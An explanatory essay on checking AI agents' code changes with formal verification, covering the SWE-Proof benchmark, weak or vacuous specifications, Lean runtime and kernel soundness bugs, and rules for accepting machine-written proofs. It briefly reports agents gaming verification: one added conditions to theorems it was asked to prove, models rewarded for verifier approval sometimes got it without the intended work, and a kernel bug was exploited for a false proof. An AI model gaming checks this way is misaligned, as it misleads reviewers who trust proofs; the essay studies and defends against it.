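The fix calls an existing function that samples the points, which in turn calls others. Verifying all of them would take too long, so Ma and colleagues model only the new or changed code. They describe each unchanged function it calls with an axiom, a statement the proof can use without proving it. Here the axiom is that the sampling function, with simplification turned off, returns exactly the original points in order. When Charalambous and colleagues stopped at a chosen call depth, they used contracts too weak to be wrong, but an axiom has to be strong enough to be useful in the proof, so it can be false. An AI agent writes each axiom, and a program then runs the real function on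 many inputs to look for a counterexample.

The agent next writes the fix in the verifier's language, which in this example is Lean. The fix is a loop that widens the box as it visits each point. Ma and colleagues did the same for all 500 issues in Lean, in Nagini, which checks Python code with contracts, and in Velvet, a small imperative language inside Lean that uses an automatic solver.

Several checks guard against a specification that is easy to prove but useless. The fixed code must verify, and the buggy code must fail against the same specification. Ma and colleagues call the second requirement the discrimination check. A mutation check then makes small changes to the fixed code, one at a time. For example, turning a < into a > in the loop would leave points outside the box, so the verifier should reject it. The verifier must reject at least 80% of the mutants for each specification.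 Overall, it rejected 99.2% of about 25,000 mutants. AI attackers also try to write incorrect programs that pass verification and correct programs that fail it.

The agents that wrote the specifications could see the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests. That is reasonable for building a benchmark, but a team reviewing a new change has neither.

### Passing the tests and being right

Ma and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all 500 issues. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the success rates would probably be higher today. Where the table gives a range, it covers the three verifiers:

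| What the agent received | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% | 58.2% (search for counterexamples) |
| The issue and a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof, in a separate run) |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% | |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof, in a separate run) |
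| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (search for counterexamples) |

When the agent was given only the issue, its patches passed the hidden tests for 425 of the 500 issues. For each of these patches, an AI auditor then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the maintainers' fix would pass. It succeeded for 134 of them. Counting those 134 as failures lowers the pass rate across all 500 issues by 26.8 percentage points. The paper describes the 134 as 26.8% of the passing patches, but they are 31.5%. One appendix describes the audit as not yet run, but the main results and the list of completed runs both include it, so the appendix is probably out of date.

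Some of the 134 patches may be acceptable alternatives to the maintainers' fix. *SWE-bench Verified* issues often leave details open, and a test written with the fix in view can require a detail that the issue doesn't. SWE-Proof's auditor discards differences that the task doesn't require, but it judges this against a specification derived from the maintainers' fix. For *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers wrote tougher tests for the same 500 issues, then revised or removed some of the tests for 53 issues because they depended on particular behaviour of the maintainers' patch. With the corrected tests, 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (about 20%) failed, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The two studies tested different patches, so the true share of wrong patches is uncertain, but a fifth to a third seems a fair estimate.

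Tests often miss how a change affects code elsewhere in the program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django. The hidden tests check the output of `escape()`, which makes text safe to put in a web page, but they never run `urlize()`, which also depends on the change. As a result, a patch that leaves out a necessary part of the fix still passes.

### What a specification was worth

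Asking the agent to write and prove its own specification didn't help it fix more bugs, although it used more than twice as much input text per issue. In one run with Nagini, 498 of the 500 submissions verified against the agent's own specification, and 86.1% of those passed the hidden tests, compared with 85.0% of submissions written without any specification. A reviewer could therefore learn almost nothing about whether a patch worked from the fact that it came with a proof.

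A correct specification helped the agent a lot, partly by showing it which functions to change. Giving the agent the formal specification instead of only the location of the fix added 6.9 points in the main results and an average of 4.1 points across four runs with Nagini. In those four runs, the specification added nothing for the 71 fixes that touch more than one file. The agent resolved 86.3% of them with either the specification or the location, and 66.5% with only the issue.

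The English specification led to the most resolved issues, so much of the benefit seems to come from telling the agent clearly what to do. But Ma and colleagues argue that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. With the English specification, the pass rate fell by 17.8 points when an auditor searched for counterexamples. With the formal ones, it fell by 0.9 points on average when submissions also had to pass the verifier. These are different checks, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that nobody ran the counterexample search on patches whose proofs the verifier had accepted. The search might have found faults in those too.

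In all four Nagini runs, the agent kept almost every clause of the specifications it received, including every requirement that the code must finish, so it didn't cheat by weakening them.

### What the agents' specifications left out

Ma and colleagues also asked the agent to write only a specification and an example program that met it. Three AI judges then examined each specification, running programs through the verifier and testing axioms on the real code. On average, 56% of the specifications passed, ranging from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean.

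A specification can be faulty because it excludes inputs the code should handle, assumes something false about an existing function, demands something that correct code doesn't do, or accepts buggy code. Demanding something wrong was the most common of these faults, affecting 13.1% of specifications. But 42.5% were not faithful, meaning they didn't cover all the behaviour the task called for.

One Django issue shows what that looks like. A form lets users pick a date, and the server crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The code already handled impossible dates by returning text such as "2017-0-23". The agent made it handle enormous numbers in the same way, but the maintainers wanted a different result:

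```
agent's specification
    valid date          →  formatted date
    anything else       →  fallback

correct specification
    valid date          →  formatted date
    impossible date     →  text such as "2017-0-23"
    number too large    →  "0-0-0"
```

Nagini accepted the agent's proof at the first attempt, and the patch stopped the crash. But the patch returned "1234567821345678-1-1", which contains the user's enormous year, and it failed the hidden tests. The agent had printed that text while checking its work and taken it as a sign of success. A better proof couldn't have helped, because the specification doesn't mention the text that the fallback returns and so allows both right and wrong answers.

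Sometimes no one could write a faithful specification from the issue alone. In an issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a list of probability thresholds began with a number above 1. The reporter suggested capping it at 1, but the maintainers made it infinite. The hidden tests require infinity, which the issue never mentions. In such cases, SWE-Proof allows the supplied specification to include information missing from the issue. This happens for 17 of the 500 issues under Nagini, 37 under Velvet and 11 under Lean, so the extra information accounts for a small part of the benefit of a supplied specification.

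Good specifications tended to go with good patches. When the agent wrote both, 92.3% of the specifications for failed patches were faulty, compared with 50.5% for successful ones. In the Nagini runs, 2.1% of patches failed the hidden tests when the specification passed the audit, compared with 22.3% when it didn't. A team that could audit specifications this well would have a useful warning sign that a patch might be bad. However, the judges in the specification-writing test could see the maintainers' fix, which a reviewer of new code wouldn't have.

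The agent's results also varied a lot between attempts. Over four runs with Nagini, it wrote an acceptable specification every time for 23.6% of issues and at least once for 72.2%. Comparing several independent attempts might therefore expose some of the gaps, but they could all share the same misunderstanding.

### Deleting a row from a database

Another Django issue involves two side effects. When Django deletes an object's row from the database, it should also clear the object's key in memory, to show that the row no longer exists. A shortcut for simple objects deleted the row but did not clear the key. The maintainers fixed this by adding one line.

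The Nagini specification covers the memory and part of the database. It has an axiom for the existing function that removes the row, which in simplified form is:

```
remove_rows(db, id)
    requires    the right to send one removal
    ensures     db carried out a removal for id and reported a count ≥ 0
    or raises   db refused the removal
```

The axiom does limit what the function can change in memory, but only by leaving out permissions. It doesn't require permission for the object's key, so under Nagini's permission rules the caller's proof can assume that the call leaves the key unchanged. The specification uses this to require that the key stays the same if the database rejects the removal. But Nagini never checks the body of the real function. Ma and colleagues made 93 test calls to Django's function and compared the results with the axiom, but they don't report checking for changes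 to the rest of the program's memory.

The axiom leaves out nearly all of the frame for the database. The model contains no other rows, so nobody could use it to prove that deleting customer 7 leaves customer 8 alone. The axiom also leaves out anything else the database might do in response to a deletion, such as running a trigger. These omissions hardly matter for this fix, because it doesn't change how Django removes rows, but the omitted behavior would be the most important thing to check in a patch that rewrote the removal itself.

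The specification is stricter about what the new code may do. Sending a removal uses up the permission to send one, so code that deletes twice or retries after a refusal fails verification. An earlier version accepted a program that ignored the count returned by the removal and read the database's own record instead, which would make real Django run an extra query. Ma and colleagues fixed this by giving the code no permission to read any of the database's fields. None of twenty AI-written attacks on the new version produced a wrong program that verified.

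The other two verifiers ask for less on the same issue:

| Requirement | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is empty after a successful deletion | yes | yes | yes |
| The function returns the right count | yes | yes | yes |
| The code sends exactly one removal | yes | no | no |
| The key stays if the database refuses | yes | no | no |

The Velvet and Lean versions take the number of removed rows as an input, so they need no axiom about the database. Across all 500 issues, Nagini needed 264 axioms, Velvet 80 and Lean only 3. Needing fewer axioms is sometimes safer, because Lean can often define an existing function in full, but in this example it only means that the proof doesn't cover the database.

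When the agent wrote its own Nagini specification for this issue, it required only that the key be empty afterwards and that the returned count not be negative. Its patch was identical to the maintainers' fix, and all three judges accepted the submission. But a function that emptied the key, returned 0 and never contacted the database would also meet that specification. The agent had specified the effect described in the bug report but left out the deletion from the database, which is the function's purpose.

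The English specification covers more of what must stay the same. It requires that the order of notifications around a deletion, the rules for related objects and the slower deletion path work as before. A formal specification would have to model each of these before it could include them. Listing them in English takes little effort, but a verifier can't check them in that form.

### A proof about the model, not the patch

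Even when the specification is right, the proof is about a model of the fix, which is separate from the Python patch that runs in the repository. This is true even with Nagini, whose models are also written in Python.

Ma and colleagues tested how well their models match the maintainers' fixes by running both on the same inputs, usually at least 100,000 for each model. They made about 130 million comparisons across the 500 issues and found no disagreements. AI auditors also compared each model with the fix step by step. Velvet and Lean models can't run directly against the Python code, so an agent first translated them into Python, a step Ma and colleagues call the weakest link in the guarantee.

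An agent's own patch got a lighter check, in which three AI judges read the model and the patch and voted on whether the two behaved the same. The judges accepted 99.5% of 4,987 submissions. The agents may well have translated their models accurately, but the judges may also have been lenient. Testing the judges on deliberately mismatched pairs would help settle this, but Ma and colleagues don't report such a test.

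This gap matters most for unwanted side effects. Suppose an agent verifies a model of `transfer` and then adds the usage counter only to the Python version. The proof is still valid because the model has no counter, so someone has to read the patch to notice the extra lines.

Training can make agents much better at the proofs without making their patches equally reliable. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models using feedback from a verifier. On held-out SWE-Proof tasks, with the correct specification supplied, the share of programs that verified rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the models also had to produce a patch for the repository, the share of patches that passed the hidden tests rose from 59.6% to only 72.5%.

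SWE-Proof has also revised 449 of its 500 Nagini specifications since Opus 4.8 was tested, changing at least one clause in nearly all of them. The published scores therefore partly reflect older and perhaps weaker specifications.

### Larger changes

The fixes in SWE-bench Verified are small. They change 14 lines and two functions on average, and 429 of the 500 change only one file. Ma and colleagues therefore applied the same method to the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes average 146 lines and nine functions. For 242 of these tasks, they built specifications that passed every check under every verifier.

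Two more tasks worked under some verifiers. The other 22 failed under all of them because pre- and postconditions couldn't distinguish the new code from the old:

- 16 only renamed or moved code
- 2 changed how other code calls a function
- 2 changed how a program stores its data internally
- 2 changed external side effects

Regression verification, which compares the new version with the old, would suit most of the first group. Of the two side-effect tasks, one removes an input handle that Ansible, a tool for managing servers, used to pass to its worker processes. The other is in the web browser qutebrowser, whose code delivers the same files in the same order before and after the change. A third task also involves side effects, although Ma and colleagues list it under changes to function calls. It replaces a returned true or false with actions that accept or reject something, and the hidden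 tests don't detect the difference.

Side effects could cause trouble in more than two or three of the 266 tasks. A task is included if some computed value separates the fixed code from the old code, and if the same patch also writes to a file, the specification can ignore the write. The Nagini specifications for these larger fixes model 1.22 functions on average, slightly fewer than the 1.41 for the small ones. Checking a larger fix takes 29 seconds on average, close to the 26 for a small one, largely because verification covers a smaller share of the change.

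Opus 4.8 did much worse on this set. Given only the issue, it resolved 61.2% of the 242 tasks, but only 17.4% of the 242 had a patch that also survived the search for counterexamples. The auditor therefore overturned about seven in ten of the passing patches. Hidden tests can miss more in larger patches, but larger patches also leave more room for harmless differences from the maintainers' version, so the share that is wrong could be lower than seven in ten.

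A correct formal specification no longer helped. Agents given one resolved between 55.8% and 59.9% of the issues, slightly fewer than agents given only the issue. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification focused the agent on one part of a fix that needed changes in many places. Agents given the English specification resolved 73.1%, perhaps because it could cover more of those places. Agents that had to write their own formal specifications resolved only about 50%.

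Agents' everyday changes look more like the fixes in SWE-bench Pro than those in SWE-bench Verified, at least in the number of files. Most pull requests that agents start on GitHub alter several files, compared with 14% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. The fixes in SWE-bench Pro alter 3.4 files on average. But not all projects use agents for large changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) studied popular Python projects up to November 2025. It found that agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured tasks, and that most differences between merged pull requests from agents and from people were small in practice.

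Both benchmarks also consist of fixes that maintainers accepted, while reviewers must handle everything agents submit. Research cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that maintainers are less likely to merge an agent's larger changes, so the pull requests waiting for review are probably larger than the merged ones. In an extreme case, the rewrite of Bun added about 7,000 times as many lines as the average SWE-bench Pro fix changes.

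## What can still be wrong with verified code?

The agent's patch to Django's date form had a valid proof but failed the hidden tests because its specification left out the text to return. Verified code can also be wrong because nobody stated the property that matters, because the proof relies on something wrong, or because the proof checker accepts an invalid proof. All of these happened in 2026.

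### Nobody stated the property

lean-zip is a library for compressing files, written in Lean. Ten AI agents built it and proved theorems about it without human help. One of the main theorems, slightly simplified, is:

```
for all data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level,
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a researcher had a Claude agent attack the library. The researcher first removed the theorems and the documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code that it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which executed the code 105,823,818 times, and wrote another 48 test files by hand, based on known kinds of flaw in the C library zlib.

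None of this turned up a memory error in the library's Lean code, but Claude found a way to crash the program. A ZIP archive lists the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip's archive reader used that number without comparing it with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that lists several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data makes lean-zip request more memory than any machine has. The standard unzip tool compares the two sizes first.

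lean-zip's theorems were all true, but they covered only compression and decompression, and the module that reads archives had none. Extending the round-trip theorem to archives wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and attackers write their own files. The theorem alone also doesn't guarantee that compressed data gets smaller, since it would hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged.

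The clean result for the proved code is only modest evidence that the proofs helped. Ordinary Lean code doesn't handle raw pointers, so a Lean library without any theorems should have few memory errors too. The fuzzers and memory checkers also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the round-trip theorem rules out wrong output.

### The proof relied on something that was wrong

Claude found a more serious bug in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs use to allocate memory and read files. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24, to leave room for its own records. The largest n that fits in a 64-bit number is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps round to 23. For that n, the runtime allocated about 23 bytes and then copied in the whole file, overwriting whatever came next in the heap. Hoare warned about this kind of integer wraparound in 1969.

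The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and an archive with a false size was enough to trigger it. Lean's developers fixed it in April. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), they also added overflow checks wherever else the runtime allocates memory, so that a similar mistake would crash the program instead of corrupting its data.

A bug like this undermines every frame in the program. Suppose the bank has a verified Lean version of transfer, and a caller has proved that account c still holds 200 after the call. If another part of the program then reads a malicious file, the runtime could overwrite c's balance even though no Lean function wrote to it. The proof relies on the runtime writing only to memory it has properly allocated.

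A proof about the compiled program, like those Anthropic published for 123 libraries, doesn't rely on this particular assumption, because the runtime is part of the binary.

When an agent copies a program into a proof language, the proof also relies on the copy being accurate. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a test in which AI models write formal models of real distributed systems. The formal models scored close to 100% for syntax but only around 46% for matching the behaviour of the code. One modelled ZooKeeper, a program whose servers elect a leader by voting. The real code overwrites a server's old vote when a new one arrives, but the formal model kept both. A proof about that model could be valid without applying to the real code.

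### The checker accepted a false proof

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the bug let users prove the statement "False". Every other statement follows from "False", so someone could also have proved that transferring 30 from an account to itself leaves the balance at 100, even though the original transfer leaves it at 130.

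The developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported and released the fix the same day in version 4.32.2. An honest mistake was unlikely to trigger the bug, since Lean normally catches such errors before they reach the kernel. But it was the second soundness bug in a week. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the first, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

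The usual protection against kernel bugs is an independent checker, a separate program that reads the finished proof and checks it again. A false proof then has to pass two programs written by different people. Lean's main independent checker, nanoda, is written in Rust. In this case the protection failed because a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof, due to an unrelated bug that its developer had only just fixed. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), nanoda never had the kernel's bug, but users who need to guard against malicious proofs should keep it up to date. Another checker, lean4lean, did have the kernel's bug because its developers had based that part of it on the kernel's code.

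Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs often fail in different places, but not how often a second checker catches a false proof in normal use, because Selsam was looking for such mistakes.

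Lean has added more checkers since then, and version 4.35.0 comes with four besides the official kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under the close supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, and proved that it never accepts a proof of "False", assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche is itself a Lean program, so it relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and Claude found the heap overflow in that runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers and runtimes.

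So far, the danger from coding agents seems small. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The online post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* says that anyone who reviewed the false Collatz proof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude. The post predicts that a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year, though another person disputes this. It also notes that Kumar's publication helped to promote a company that uses a rival proof checker.

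### The specification was empty

Weak specifications are much more common than kernel bugs, and they are easy to overlook when the only published number is how often the verifier accepted the code. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave AI models 12,504 formal specifications. The 2025 models produced code that verified for 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The models couldn't leave out the specifications because the benchmark supplied them. The same success rate would mean much less if a model started from an English description and wrote both the specification and the code.

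Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, split the word "verified" into three questions, which they call failure surfaces:

- Does the verifier accept the code?
- Does the code's contract refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. If the method has no postcondition, Dafny accepts it whatever number it returns. If the postcondition is only that the result is at least 0, Dafny accepts a method that always returns 0. To answer the second question, Vempaty and colleagues look for a postcondition that uses a definition from a separate specification file, such as a condition called MaxCorrect. This check rejects both methods. But if the file defines MaxCorrect as "the result is at least 0", a method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes the first two checks and fails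 only the third.

Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a system that other researchers had published in 2025. In that system, a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They rebuilt it with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each of 1,447 short programming problems from three benchmarks:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
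|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition uses the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those, Dafny proved only that the program finishes and avoids errors such as reading past the end of an array, not that it gives the right answer.

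Claude was probably following an example in the 2025 system's instructions, not cheating. The example has no postcondition. It instead lists expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Most of the programs were right, since 94.2% of the HumanEval programs without a postcondition passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs didn't show this.

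The 1.9% probably understates the share of programs that had a useful contract. The check tests only for a reference to the specification file, so it rejects a good postcondition written directly in the method, such as "the result is twice x". The 5.3% is a better upper limit on the share of programs whose results Dafny had proved anything about.

An empty contract in Dafny still limits side effects, because a method can't change existing objects unless a "modifies" clause allows it. Dafny would therefore reject the real body of transfer, which changes two balances, and accept a body that does nothing. If an agent added "modifies a, b" to get the real body accepted but wrote no postcondition, Dafny would accept any change to the two accounts, including one that adds money to both. Short programming puzzles rarely need to change existing objects, so the study doesn't show how often agents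 add a "modifies" clause without a postcondition.

### Wrong contracts on right code

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG. Emergence AI's *VCG* reports that the company audited the system before launch and found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted didn't refer to the specification. VCG now rejects such components automatically, in less than a hundredth of a second each.

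Verified programs can still fail tests. VCG produced a fully verified program in 1,080 of 2,080 attempts on one set of Rust problems, and 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder set, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. The cause may be the specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, or the tests themselves, and the study doesn't separate these. Emergence AI thinks VCG's main problem is specifications based on a misreading of the requirements.

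Vempaty and colleagues then examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs from the harder set that had passed the hidden tests. They turned each postcondition into a small program and tested whether it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They also checked that each precondition matched the one the problem called for. Only 535 (41%) passed every check. The rest seem to be working code with faulty specifications. A faulty specification may do no harm when the code ships, but the verifier will also use it to check the next edit. If the specification accepts wrong answers, an agent could later break the function and the code would still pass verification.

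A contract can also be wrong because its precondition is impossible to meet. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a study of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one system a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The system translated x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean will accept a proof of the false step. In the same way, a verifier will accept a proof that wrong code is correct if no caller can meet the code's precondition.

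One study found that 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. AI reviewers don't reliably catch such errors. In a study of AI-written specifications for Rust, they missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

A reader can also overestimate what a proof covers, even when the specification is fine. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI claimed only that the code went with the papers. Describing a code change as "verified" could mislead a reviewer in the same way if the change alters twenty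 functions and the proof covers only one helper function.

### Rules for accepting a machine-written proof

Models rewarded for a verifier's approval have sometimes obtained it without doing the intended work. A team's procedure for accepting proofs therefore needs to work even if the agent is careless or dishonest. The Lean Language Reference describes such a procedure in *Validating a Lean Proof*, which groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends the strictest checks for both.

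The agent must not be able to change the specification. In Lean, someone writes the theorem in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator accepts the agent's proof only if it proves exactly that theorem. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), from the University of Washington's programming-languages group (UW PLSE), describes an agent that was proving theorems from a researcher's paper. While checking its work, the researcher noticed that it had added conditions to some of the theorems. Comparator would have rejected the proofs of the altered theorems automatically.

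For transfer, the trusted file would hold the contract and every definition it uses, such as valid_account, because editing a definition also changes the contract's meaning.

The team also needs a list of everything the proof assumes, and should reject any assumption that nobody has approved. Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, whether directly or through other theorems. Comparator takes a list of permitted axioms, and the example configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists only Lean's three standard ones.

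An assumed proof can hide a mistake for a long time. Symbolic Software (2026) describes a case in libcrux, a cryptography library that includes ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. The library's status page listed one ML-KEM module as verified, but a build setting made the verifier assume the proof that this module matched its specification. The specification had contained an error since its first version in August 2024, and the verifier never compared the specification with the code. This is one side's account, and the library's developers have published a response to the criticisms.

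Code with side effects can't follow this rule as strictly as mathematics can. A proof about a database write needs an axiom about the database, and SWE-Proof's Nagini specifications needed 264 axioms for 500 small fixes. A team can't reject them all, so someone has to approve each one, and the agent must not be able to add more. Axioms that the agent wrote need particular care. If it misunderstood how a payment service reports a refusal, the code and the axiom could contain the same mistake, and the proof would still succeed.

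Finally, the team should check the proof again in a clean environment. Building a Lean project runs code that the agent wrote, which could in principle tamper with the machine and make its results untrustworthy. Comparator therefore builds the project in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports the finished proof. It then checks the proof outside the sandbox with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both. Using both is safer because, according to The Lean Language Reference, some of the kernel bugs fixed in 2026 also affected comparator when it ran without an independent checker.

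Most proofs are quick to recheck. The checker con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. Very large proofs are harder to recheck. Xena reports that the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

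| What went wrong | Do the rules stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent changed the theorem it had to prove | Yes |
| The proof uses an assumption that nobody approved | Yes |
| The kernel has a soundness bug | Usually, if an up-to-date independent checker also runs |
| The compiler or runtime has a bug | No |
| An approved axiom or model doesn't match the real system | No |
| The trusted specification is too weak | No |
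| Nobody stated the property | No |

The Lean Language Reference acknowledges that Lean can't determine whether a statement is the intended one. A person has to read the statement to check, which can be difficult even when it is short. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but doesn't require the numbers to be positive. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other statements depend on long definitions. A reader would need to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry.

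Anyone who tried to prove the statement about Fermat would discover the mistake, because no valid proof exists. Trying to prove a statement that is too weak doesn't reveal the problem, because leaving things out makes the statement easier to prove. Discrimination and mutation checks like those in SWE-Proof can expose some weak specifications, but they need a correct version of the code, which a team reviewing a new feature may not have.

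Putting a weak contract in a trusted file also preserves its gaps. If the bank's contract for withdraw had no "modifies" line, the version that empties the transaction history could pass all of these checks, unless the verifier treats a missing line as a ban on changes, as Dafny does.

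## How could verification fit into the review of changes made by agents?

A contract that leaves out part of what a function should do can still limit the harm the function does, as long as its "modifies" line is tight. Take the page that shows a bank's customers their monthly statement. A complete specification would have to cover layout, wording, currencies and a good deal of taste, and probably nobody will ever write one. Keles compares such software to a car seat, which has design guidelines but no formula for being right, while a database is more like the engine. But people can state some properties even of a car seat, and for the statement page one of them takes a single line:

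```
show_statement(account)
  modifies   nothing
```

An agent can redesign the page freely. If the new code adds up the payments wrongly, the proof will still succeed and customers will see a wrong number, but the function can't change anyone's balance, because its "modifies" line limits what it can change. A manager who doesn't program could read that line, and a verifier can check any body the agent writes against it, given "modifies" lines for the functions the body calls.

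The idea also works for effects outside memory. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (Arquint, Kishor and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of separation logic in which sending a message requires a permission, just as writing to a memory cell does. The library function that sends the message has a contract that requires the permission and uses it up. If the bank gives pay_rent permission to send one email, to the tenant, a patch that emails every customer would fail verification, as would one that sends the tenant's details to another address. As with a database call, the check relies on a correct description of the library function.

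With only a "modifies" line, `transfer` could set both balances to zero, so the contract also needs a few invariants, such as that the total amount of money stays the same.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose the bank asks an agent to charge a fee of 2 on transfers abroad and to show it on the monthly statement. Of the bank's 1,000 functions, 20 handle money, and the bank verifies only those. Before the agent starts, an engineer approves this contract, where "fees" is the bank's own account:

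```
transfer(a, b, n)
  requires   a, b and fees are three different accounts,
             and none of their balances is below zero
  modifies   a.balance, b.balance, fees.balance
  ensures    the three balances have the same total as before,
             and none of them is below zero
```

The contract doesn't specify the size of the fee or when to charge it. Even a function that moved money from b to a would satisfy it. The engineer keeps the contract in a file that the agent can't edit.

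The agent's change adds 400 lines across nine functions. An analyser such as Infer examines all nine and finds that `transfer` could crash. The function that looks up a country's fee returns null if the country isn't on the bank's list, and `transfer` doesn't check for null. The agent sets the fee to zero in that case, and the warning disappears.

The verifier then tries to prove transfer and fails, because the new code makes two writes that the contract doesn't permit. One is to the usage counter, which the agent has added again. The other is to a new field that stores each customer's fees for the month, so that the statement page can show them. The agent deletes the counter but asks for permission to write to the field:

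```
  modifies   a.balance, b.balance, fees.balance
+ modifies   a.fees_this_month
```

The engineer reads this one line instead of 400, decides the request is reasonable and approves it. The functions that call `transfer` need the same line in their contracts, so a well-designed tool would show it once, with a list of the functions it applies to. The verifier runs again and accepts `transfer` and its callers.

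Tests cover what the contract leaves out. For example, tests can check that a transfer of 100 takes 102 from the sender if it goes abroad and 100 if it is domestic, and that the statement lists the fee. These tests would catch a function that did nothing, charged a fee of 3 or moved the money the wrong way.

| Step | What a pass means | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves the contract | Someone chose these limits | Harm that the engineer didn't think of |
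| The analyser runs on the whole change | It found no bug of the kinds it looks for | Wrong amounts |
| The verifier checks the functions that handle money | They meet their contracts on every permitted input, if the trusted base is right | A fee of 3 instead of 2 |
| Tests run | The answers are right for the tested inputs | Mistakes on other inputs |
| An engineer reads changes to contracts | No function gained authority without approval | Mistakes within the existing limits |

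The change passes all five steps, even though it has a fault that lets customers send money for free to any country that isn't on the list. The analyser reports nothing because the crash is gone, the total of the three balances is still right, and no test uses a missing country. The engineer didn't see the line that sets the fee to zero because it isn't part of a contract. The bank might have preferred to refuse such transfers, but nobody made that decision. Once someone notices the fault, the engineer can add a rule for these transfers to the contract, and the verifier will check every later change against it.

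### Proving the core and analysing the rest

A more basic weakness of the process above is that the proofs cover only 20 functions. Any of the other 980 could write to a balance directly or call transfer with the same account twice. Verifying all 980 would close the gap, but each would need a contract.

Arquint and colleagues found a method that takes less work and tried it on the AWS Systems Manager Agent, a program of more than 100,000 lines that Amazon's customers use to manage their cloud machines. Despite its name, the agent is an ordinary background program, not an AI. It offers encrypted remote sessions. The researchers wanted to prove that an attacker who controls the network can't learn a session's keys, and that both ends agree on the keys and on each other's identity. Verifying only the code that sets up the keys would not be enough, because a line anywhere else in the program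 could write a key to a log.

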